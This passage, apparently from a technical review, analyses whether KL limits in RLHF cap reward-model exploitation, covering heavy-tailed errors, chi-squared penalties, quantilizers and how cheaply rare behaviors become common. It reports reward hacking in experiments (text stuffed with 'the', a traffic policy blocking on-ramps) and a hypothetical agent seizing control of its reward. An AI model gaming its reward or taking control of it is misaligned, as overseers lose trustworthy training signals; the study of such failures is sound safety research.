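Using any of these guarantees requires a value for σ, which depends on the unobserved true reward. Mroueh acknowledges that developers may know the tails of the proxy reward but do not know those of the true reward. Scoring a sample of the reference policy's responses more carefully helps only to a limited extent, because σ depends on errors that the sample may not contain.

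Suppose one response in 10,000 has an error of 10 and the rest have none. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the error, which would suggest that σ is zero. Using the exact standard deviation, 0.1, as σ would give a limit of 0.4 on the rise in mean error at 8 nats. But a policy with a KL of 8 nats can give the overrated response 90% of the time, for a mean error of about 9. The smallest valid σ is 2.33, which allows a rise of 9.3.

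Another of Mroueh's bounds uses the scale under the trained policy, σ_π, and reverses the KL:

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ σ_π·√(2·KL(π0‖π)).

This bound can be tighter when training has made the errors more uniform. If the error goes from a standard Gaussian to one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the original bound gives 2.15 and this one gives 2.10. But estimating σ_π requires the true rewards of the trained policy's responses, and anyone who has those can measure the mean error directly.

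Both bounds limit only the change in average proxy error from the reference policy. If the proxy already overrates the reference's responses by 1 on average, the new policy's average error can be as large as the bound plus 1.

### Averaging over prompts

Mroueh proves the square-root bound for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If every prompt has the same σ, the bound also holds for the mean error when only the mean KL is limited. If σ varies, the bound uses the root mean square of σ instead. When σ is 10 on 1% of prompts and 1 on the rest, the root mean square is only 1.41, so the bound on the mean error gives little indication of how large the error can be on the prompts where the proxy is worst.

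The mean KL can also come almost entirely from a few prompts. If the KL is 200 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, the mean is 2 nats. With σ = 1, the error could then rise by 20 on those prompts but by only 0.2 on average. If those prompts were requests for dangerous information, the average would be a poor measure of safety.

Best-of-N does not have this problem, because Beirami and colleagues prove its KL limit for each prompt separately. At N = 1,000, the KL on each prompt is at most 5.9 nats, and the mean error can rise by at most 3.44 times that prompt's σ.

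## When does a KL limit place no bound on exploitation?

The square-root bound relies on extreme overestimates being very rare under the reference policy. They are more common when the error is heavy-tailed, because the probability of an error above t then falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case the change-of-measure inequality gives no limit, and a better proof would not help, because Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL from the first is as small as we like.

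### A large gain for almost no KL

Pick a threshold t that the error exceeds with probability q under the reference. Raise that probability to p, keep the relative probabilities of all values above t, and scale down everything else to compensate. The probability ratio is then p/q above the threshold and (1−p)/(1−q) below it, so

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Its mean is 2, and the errors above t average 2t. At t = 10,000, the probability q of exceeding t is one in 100 million. Raising that probability to p = 0.001 makes the first term of the KL, p ln(p/q), equal to 0.0115 and the second, (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), equal to −0.0010, for a total of 0.0105 nats. The mean rises by about 0.001 · 20,000 = 20. If the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the mean by at most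 0.145.

| Threshold t | q | p | KL (nats) | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.0197 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |

The gain is proportional to t, while the KL depends on log(1/q). With this tail, a threshold 100 times higher multiplies the gain by 100 and less than doubles the KL. With an exponential tail, q = exp(−t), so log(1/q) equals t and the KL rises as fast as the gain. A tail is heavy if log(1/q) grows more slowly than t. The general proof sets p = c/t for a constant c. As t increases, the rise in the mean stays at c or more while the KL goes to zero.

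To turn this into a policy, Kwa and colleagues multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the new and original policies equals the KL between their reward distributions.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL keeps its mean close to the reference's, even if the proxy's mean rises a lot. For a true reward between 0 and 1, 0.0105 nats can change the mean by at most √(0.0105/2), or about 0.07. A policy can therefore score 20 points higher on the proxy and be no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The KL limit still caps the loss of true reward here, but a higher proxy reward is no longer evidence of improvement. If rare responses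 can be extremely harmful, so that the true reward has a heavy lower tail, a KL limit does not cap the loss.

### What light tails and independence guarantee

The paper's positive theorem, that a weak enough KL penalty makes the true reward arbitrarily high, requires light tails, a true reward with no upper limit, and an error that is independent of the true reward under the reference. The tilted policy reweights the reference by exp(r̂/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(e/β), so independence lets the tilt act on the true reward and the error separately. Lowering β then raises the mean true reward as if there were no error. For this to work at every β, the tails must be lighter than exponential. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for β ≤ 1, and no optimal policy exists.

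Kwa and colleagues find a similar division when optimization keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, again assuming that the error and the true reward are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the mean true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference's mean as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward grows without limit.

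They also simulated best-of-N with N up to 65,536. In most cases, the true reward's standard deviation was twice the error's. With Gaussian errors, the true reward kept rising. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student t), it usually rose at first, then began to fall at around N = 100 or 1,000, a KL divergence of about 4 to 6 nats. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, optimization never noticeably increased the true reward.

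### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which should stabilize if the tail is heavy. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

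A sample of 16,000 reveals little about much rarer responses, and the example above relied on responses with a probability of one in 100 million. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets around a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL of about

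0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

It gains only 0.01·(2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.02 points of reward. (The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.7, which would make the KL negative, and gives the gain as 0.026.) With the same KL of 13.35 nats, a policy could choose only from the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses and gain far more.

This search found no way to exploit Starling at low KL divergence, though a stronger search might. The tests also measured the proxy reward rather than its error. The proxy could be light-tailed even with a heavy-tailed error if the true reward had an equally heavy tail that offset the error, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

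To see the failure in training, they built a proxy with a heavy-tailed error by treating a reward model as the true reward and adding a term that depended on how often "the" appeared. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, using a controller that adjusted β toward a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later completions contained very large numbers of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Such text is very unlikely under the original model, so the controller probably failed to keep KL near its target. The run shows that an adjustable penalty can fail under heavy-tailed errors, but it does not show that training finds the low-KL policies described in the theorem.

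### Does the theorem describe real training?

A language model with a limited response length has a finite number of responses, so its reward is bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Developers can also clip the reward. In either case a KL limit bounds the mean error, but the bound may be far too high to help. If we cap the error in the earlier example at 20,000, the same 0.0105 nats still raise the mean by 15, compared with 20 without the cap, while the square-root bound is about 1,450. At 2 nats that bound equals the full range of the error, however large the range is, so it gives no protection at Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats.

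Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would score a large loss the same as a ruinous one, so the agent would have no incentive to treat them differently.

The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may never find them. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL both grow during training, which could allow the true reward to grow too. A learner that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of seeing one with a probability of one in 100 million, and developers could easily notice a score thousands of times higher than usual. But training can find bad policies more easily when the error grows gradually, as it did with each extra "the".

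Ordinary optimization can also exploit a heavy tail, though less extremely than in the theorem. If the proxy ranks responses by an error with the 1/t² tail, best-of-N returns a response with a mean error of about √(πN). That is 56 at N = 1,000, where the KL is 5.9 nats, and 560 at N = 100,000, where the KL is 10.5 nats. The mean error grows exponentially with the KL, whereas with Gaussian errors it grows roughly as the square root of the KL.

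The positive theorem also assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, which seems unlikely in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between the two explains why the true reward eventually fell in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also show that it is not enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the proxy reward threshold rises, the selected responses come increasingly from the range between −1 and 1, so their mean true reward stays bounded. The paper gives the limit of this mean as 0, but it is 1, because within that range a response with a higher true reward is still more likely to pass the threshold.

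Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot know the error's tail in advance, because that would require writing down the true goal. They cite work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang showing that when the error's tail is heavy enough relative to the true reward's, further optimization can lower the true reward without limit. Maier and colleagues consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization. Their argument supports caution, but it does not show that the tail is heavy, and the theorems they cite cover particular families of distributions. If the tail is heavy, a KL limit would be a poor way to limit optimization.

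### Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead

A different divergence can give a bound with a much weaker assumption about the tail. Write w = π/π0 for the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_π0[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

Let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the proxy error under the reference. The average of w − 1 under the reference is zero, so

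E_π[e] − E_π0[e] = E_π0[(w − 1)(e − μ)] ≤ s·√χ².

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. Applying it to w·e instead gives E_π[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²)·MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error under the reference. Tang and colleagues' reward error has this form.

In the three-response example at β = 1, χ² is 1.41 and s is 0.30, so the chi-squared bound on the rise in mean error is 0.35. The actual rise is 0.33, and the KL bound is 0.76 even with the best value of σ. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL of 0.0105 nats has a χ² of about 100, so a strict chi-squared limit would exclude that policy.

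A chi-squared limit bounds the mean error only if the error has finite variance. The 1/t² tail has infinite variance, so a chi-squared limit gives no bound there either. A 1/t³ tail has finite variance, with standard deviation s = 0.87. A KL limit still places no bound on the mean error, but a chi-squared limit of 100 keeps the rise in mean error below 8.7.

A penalty on χ² also limits the harm without a separate budget. Suppose a policy does at least as well as the reference on the proxy reward minus β·χ². Its proxy gain is then at least β·χ², and its error has risen by at most s·√χ², so

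gain in true reward ≥ β·χ² − s·√χ² ≥ −s²/(4β).

With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the true reward can fall by at most 0.05.

The chi-squared bound becomes loose when the policy changes a lot. The KL is the average of log w under π, which is at most the logarithm of the average of w, so KL ≤ log(1 + χ²). A policy with a KL of 10 nats therefore has a χ² of at least 22,025, and even with s = 0.1 the bound allows the error to rise by 14.8. The KL bound is tighter for Gaussian errors. For a Gaussian tilted by 2 nats, it allows a rise of 2 standard deviations, while the chi-squared bound allows 7.3. A developer also has to estimate s, which raises the same problem as estimating σ.

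### Correlated proxies and long trajectories

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the same inequality to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure the gains Δr and Δr̂ over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. They prove that

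Δr ≥ ( Δr̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ) / ρ.

The proof uses the difference between the standardized proxy and ρ times the standardized true reward. This difference has variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy.

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy can rise by at most 1 standard deviation. A rise of 0.9 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.375, but with a rise of 0.5 the true reward could fall by 0.125. With ρ = 0.3, the proxy gain must exceed 95% of its largest possible value to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In those environments, maximizing the bound would prevent reward hacking but also miss the improvement.

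Their χ² compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. RLHF penalties usually compare action probabilities in the states the policy visits. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two are equivalent if we treat the reply as one action. Over many steps, small changes in behavior can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin to save money pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of divergences, a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions cannot in general guarantee an improvement in true reward.

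They tested the penalties in five settings. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway. In RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight they tried.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
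|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

For insulin, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, and changing from KL to χ² added little. Changing the divergence mattered more in the gridworld, a small simulated garden where a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF, χ² did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best weight also required the true reward, which developers do not have.

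Another drawback of comparing occupancy measures is that the divergence has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train an extra network to distinguish the two policies' behavior and estimate the divergence from its output, but the theorem assumes the exact value.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The one-line change to DPO that Huang and colleagues propose, called χPO, needs no extra network. It replaces log w in the loss with w + log w and clips the result. This corresponds to subtracting β times the KL plus half of χ². At the optimum,

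r̂ = β·(w + log w) + constant.

With a KL penalty alone, w grows exponentially with the reward, but under the mixed penalty, large values of w grow only about linearly. For rewards with a range of 1 and β = 0.05, w can reach roughly 20 instead of hundreds of millions.

In the three-response example, the policy with a KL penalty at β = 0.25 produced the odd string C 99% of the time. The mixed penalty at the same β gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. The mean true reward is 0.68, compared with at most 0.475 under a KL penalty with any β. The new policy's KL is 0.53 nats, close to the KL at which the KL-penalized policy does best, so the improvement comes from moving probability to different responses rather than from a smaller KL. The mixed penalty still fails if β is too small. At β = 0.02, C has a probability of 94%.

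Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, χPO's shortfall from any given policy is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² measures how far that policy is from the reference. The proof relies on the penalty growing in proportion to χ² while the possible error grows only as its square root. The bound includes a factor of exp(2R) for rewards with range R, or about 22,000 at R = 5. This factor comes from the standard model of preferences, in which comparisons between responses with very different rewards almost always have the same result and so reveal little about the size of the gap. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and the theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy for the true reward. Like the theorem of Liu and colleagues, it does not cover a bias shared by everyone who made the comparisons.

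One experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o judging how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. At a standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.005, and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. χPO was much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training, though its best result was hardly better than DPO's. It also stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall.

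## How much KL does it cost to make a rare behavior common?

A limit on the average proxy error depends on the error's tail under the reference policy. For a single kind of behavior, such as revealing a password, a KL limit bounds how often the optimized policy does it. This bound needs no assumption about tails and, for a given KL limit, depends only on how often the reference policy does it. But the KL needed to make a behavior common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a behavior can become common within ordinary KL limits even if it was too rare for any test of the reference policy to find.

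### The cheapest way to raise a probability

Let p be the probability of the behavior under the reference π0, and q its probability under the new policy π. Sorting responses into those that show the behavior and those that don't splits the KL exactly:

KL(π‖π0) = kl(q, p) + q·D₁ + (1−q)·D₀, where

kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

D₁ is the KL between the two policies among responses that show the behavior, and D₀ is the KL among the others. Neither can be negative, so the total KL is at least kl(q, p). A policy reaches this minimum if it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, as the policy built for heavy-tailed errors does. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) uses the same reduction to two outcomes for a family of divergences.

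For certainty, q = 1, the formula becomes ln(1/p). The table gives the minimum KL in nats.

| Reference probability p | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Making a behavior certain takes only 6.9 more nats of KL if it is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy. Making it more common but not certain takes much less. With 0.08 nats, a policy can show a one-in-a-million behavior 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the reference.

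Training with a KL penalty with coefficient β finds this minimum-KL policy if the proxy gives the behavior a bonus b and otherwise scores all responses equally. The training multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(b/β). At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.69 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to 50%.

### A ceiling on the probability

To turn the price into a limit on q, write kl(q, p) as q·ln(1/p) + (1−q)·ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative and h(q) is at most ln 2, so a policy with a KL of at most K satisfies

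q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this inequality in bits, where ln 2 becomes 1. With K = 10 nats and p = one in a million, the ceiling is 0.77 and the exact maximum is 0.76. The exact formula is better for small budgets, where the ceiling is loose. At K = 0 the policy can't have changed, but the ceiling still allows a one-in-a-million behavior to reach 5% probability.

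The ceiling is below 1 only if p is less than half of exp(−K), and p must be far smaller than that to guarantee that the behavior stays rare. Even by the exact formula, q is guaranteed to stay below 1% only if p is below about 10⁻⁴⁶ when K is 1 nat, or about 10⁻⁴³⁷ when K is 10 nats.

A particular long string can be this improbable, like the high-scoring one that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model. But a behavior usually includes many possible responses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. For example, a password can appear in many different sentences.

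In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. The ceiling supports this only when ln(1/p) is many times larger than K. They also argue that total variation distance would be a worse choice. In the two-outcome case, a total variation limit of 0.01 lets any behavior reach a probability of 1%, however rare it was, whereas the KL divergence needed to reach 1% is larger for rarer behaviors.

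### What ordinary budgets allow

Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior with an initial probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty, or to make one with an initial probability of one in 2 billion occur half the time.

Per-token divergences add up, so the same drift per token produces a larger total KL in a longer response. A policy that drifts by 0.02 nats per token reaches 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which could raise the probability of a behavior from about 2 in a billion to 1. Totals of this size are plausible, since Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats in an experiment with a language model.

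A drift of only 0.02 nats per token can make a very rare behavior common. If the reference chose between two equally likely options at every token, this drift would correspond to a new policy that chose one of them 60% of the time. In a 1,000-token response, the reference would choose that option at least 600 times with a probability of only about one in 7 billion, while the new policy would do so about half the time. The new policy's KL over the whole response is about 20 nats, but the lowest KL that achieves the same success rate is 10.7 nats.

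A policy can also concentrate its drift in a single token. If one token determines whether the model carries out a harmful request, the policy can diverge from the reference by 13.8 nats at that token and match the reference everywhere else. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, this is 0.014 nats per token.

These figures are upper limits for a given KL budget. Much of the KL in a real training run comes from changes in style, format or length, which leaves less for making a rare behavior common. But we can't tell from the total KL how much came from each kind of change.

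### What testing the reference can find

If a behavior has probability p under the reference, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1−p)^N, or about exp(−Np). For a one-in-a-million behavior, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3 million. N samples will usually miss behaviors much rarer than 1/N, while a KL of about ln N nats is enough to make a behavior with probability 1/N certain. Each additional nat therefore multiplies the number of samples needed to find such a behavior by about 2.7.

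A clean test gives some protection. If a million samples from the reference policy show no instance of the behavior, then its rate p under that policy is at most 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. By the formula for kl(q, p), a policy within 10 nats of the reference could still show the behavior up to 82% of the time, and a policy within 1 nat up to 10.5%. To guarantee a rate below 1% at 1 nat, developers would need more than 10⁴⁶ clean samples.

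They could use importance sampling, which weights each of the reference's responses by π/π0 so that the weighted average estimates the trained policy's behavior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this takes about exp(KL) samples when log(π/π0) stays close to its mean under π. With exp(KL + t) samples, their bound on the error shrinks like exp(−t/4), apart from a term for unusually large weights. With exp(KL − t) samples, the weights will probably average less than their expected value of 1.

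To illustrate the threshold, suppose a policy always shows a behavior that appears in one in a million reference responses. If the policy leaves the relative probabilities of the responses with that behavior unchanged, its KL from the reference is 13.8 nats and exp(KL) is a million. A reference response then has a weight of a million if it shows the behavior and zero otherwise, so 10,000 reference responses will usually all have a weight of zero.

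However, exp(KL) can badly underestimate the number of reference samples needed to detect a rare behavior. Raising the behavior from one in a million to 1% takes 0.08 nats, and exp(0.08) is about 1.1, but one sample from the reference will almost never show it. The exp(KL) threshold doesn't apply here because log(π/π0) varies too much. To estimate an event's probability with small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis instead use KL(π_A ‖ π0), where π_A is π restricted to responses that show the event. In this example, that KL is 13.8 nats, whether the new policy shows the behavior 1% of the time or always.

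Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition for such estimates to converge. The number of samples, N, must grow faster than the density ratio of the restricted policy to the reference at typical responses that show the event. In the example this ratio is 1/p, so N·p must grow without limit. They also prove that the restricted policy's KL is at least ln(1/p), so making the behavior certain takes at least that much KL, whichever responses within the behavior the policy chooses.

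The chi-squared divergence sometimes reflects the difficulty better than KL does. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that 1 + χ² can exceed exp(KL) by any amount. If a one-in-a-million behavior rises to 50%, exp(KL) is 500 while 1 + χ² is about 250,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that variance calculations, which lead to the chi-squared figure, often greatly overstate the number of samples needed, but 250,000 samples are still too few for this behavior.

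Finding the behavior takes far fewer samples from the trained policy than from the reference. If the trained policy shows it 1% of the time, 300 responses have a 95% chance of including at least one instance. So the low KL of such a policy is a poor reason to rely on tests of the reference. Tests of the trained policy still have to include the right prompts, since a behavior that appears on only one prompt in 10,000 is rare in the overall sample even if the policy always shows it on that prompt.

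### Does the proxy have to reward the behavior?

One might reply that training has no reason to use its budget on a rare harmful behavior unless the proxy rewards it. For the exact optimum, this is correct in the following sense. The tilted policy changes a behavior's probability to

q = p·E_π0[ exp(r̂/β) | behavior ] / Z.

A behavior becomes rarer if all its responses score low. This rules out many policies that a KL limit would allow, which is a good reason not to treat the ceiling as a forecast.

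A behavior can become common even if its average proxy score is low, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring instances. Suppose a behavior appears in one in a million responses, and one in a thousand of those scores 1, while all other responses score 0. The behavior's average score is only 0.001, but at β = 0.05 the tilted policy shows it 33% of the time, with a KL of about 6.1 nats.

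A reward model is also more likely to be wrong about behaviors that are missing from its training data. If the data include 200,000 responses from the reference policy, there is an 82% chance that none shows a given one-in-a-million behavior. In that case, no comparison directly corrects a mistaken score for that behavior.

Cohen and colleagues consider a more troubling case, in which a capable agent could get the highest possible reward by taking control of how its reward is determined. The proxy would then give its highest reward to harmful actions. The agent must be able to find and carry out such a plan, so the case has little bearing on a chatbot whose reward model merely scores long answers higher. But the reply becomes less reassuring as agents become more capable.

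As with heavy-tailed errors, training must sample a behavior before it can reinforce it. This is easier if the behavior is rare because it requires several steps and the proxy rewards each one. Suppose there are three steps, each with a probability of 1% given the previous ones. A few hundred samples will probably include the first step, so training can make it common, then do the same for the second and third, without the whole sequence ever having to appear by chance. Making all three steps certain still takes 13.8 nats, the same as making a single one-in-a-million choice certain.

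### Capping the density ratio

A limit on the ratio π/π0 gives a much stronger guarantee for rare behaviors. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with such a limit, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions of a base distribution, which corresponds to the reference policy, by a proxy such as expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction φ (usually written q), weighting actions by their base probabilities.

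No action becomes more than 1/φ times as likely, so adding up the actions that show a behavior gives

probability under the quantilizer ≤ p/φ.

If the behavior's cost is never negative, its expected cost is also at most 1/φ times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of picking from the top 10%, which costs at most 10 times as much on average as following the base distribution.

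A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL could raise it to 38%.

Rényi divergences cover the ground between a KL limit and a ratio cap. They have a parameter α, and approach KL as α goes to 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. In *Robust Generalization via α-Mutual Information* (2020), Esposito, Gastpar and Issa prove a bound that, for a policy and its reference, becomes

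q ≤ p^((α−1)/α) · exp( ((α−1)/α)·D_α ).

At α = 2, where the Rényi divergence is ln(1 + χ²), limiting it to 4.6 nats keeps a one-in-a-million behavior at or below 1%. As α approaches 1, the upper bound on the behavior's probability approaches 1, so this method gives no useful bound for KL itself.

Some familiar methods also limit how much more likely any response can become. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely. With a proxy reward of range R, the exact optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely. For R = 1, this cap is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.05. A low KL measured after training does not guarantee either cap.

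In the three-response example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 30% of the reference's responses by proxy reward gives the good answer B 97% of the time and the overrated string C 3% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.97 at a KL of 1.20 nats, while no KL-penalized optimum exceeds 0.475. However, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% always gives C. A cap helps only if the harmful behavior is much rarer than φ, the fraction of responses the quantilizer picks from.

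A quantilizer may give up only a little proxy reward. If scores are Gaussian, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest average any policy can reach with a KL of 4.6 nats is 3.03. But the cap applies equally to good and bad behavior, so if the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% can solve it at most once in 10,000.

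The main objection in the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. The post also argues that quantilizing takes too much computation for the benefit. Picking from the top 1% by sampling takes about 100 draws and provides only 6.6 bits of selection. One reader replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't imitate a trusted distribution, not safer than the distribution itself. That seems right, but the developer still needs a trusted distribution that already succeeds reasonably often.

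Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Twenty independent choices from the top half can make a sequence of actions about a million times as likely. For a language model, a cap of 1.02 on each token's ratio allows a ratio of about 400 million over 1,000 tokens. A useful cap therefore has to apply to the whole response, or to the whole task if an agent takes many actions.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers another condition, that the proxy never underrates an action. If the proxy also overrates the base distribution's actions by k on average, a φ-quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/φ. No other strategy restricted to the base distribution's actions can beat the best quantilizer's guarantee, because all of the error might fall on the action whose probability the strategy increases by the largest factor.

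If the proxy can underrate actions by up to c, the guarantee weakens by a further c·(1−φ)/φ. At φ = 0.01, underestimates of up to 1 point weaken it by 99 points. Large overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the base distribution's average error, but a quantilizer may select the overrated actions without the underrated ones. If overestimates have a limit but underestimates don't, either copying the base distribution or fully optimizing the proxy gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying gives a guarantee.

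Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy reward measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and quantilizers earned more true reward. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer using the top 1% did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

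These experiments test only an approximation, because Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings, which does not strictly enforce the ratio cap. The pinball task had 380 recordings, so the top 1% contained about four. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought considers training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling makes training unnecessary when φ is 0.01, but when φ is one in a million, each response would take about a million draws.

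## Can limiting information about the scores limit the exploitation of noise?

Some of a reward model's errors are due to chance. If developers retrained it on comparisons from different people, it would overrate different responses. A policy can exploit these errors only if its choices depend on where they happened to fall. Limiting that dependence therefore limits the damage, and a KL budget is one way to limit it.

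### Choosing among 1,000 equal options

Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true reward of 0, and each one's score is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick the highest-scoring response, its score will be 3.24 on average, even though its true reward is 0.

Mutual information measures how much the choice depends on the scores. Let T be the chosen response, p(T) its distribution averaged over all draws of the noise, and p(T|r̂) its distribution for one particular set of scores. Then

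I = E[ KL( p(T|r̂) ‖ p(T) ) ].

The mutual information I between the choice and the scores is zero if the choice ignores the scores. In the example, every response is equally likely to be chosen before the scores are known, and the scores determine the choice, so I = ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. This is the maximum for 1,000 options.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that if the noise in each option's score is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

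|E[ r̂(T) − μ(T) ]| ≤ σ√(2I),

where μ(T) is the average score that the chosen option would get over fresh draws of the noise. In the example, the limit is 3.7 and the actual value is 3.24.

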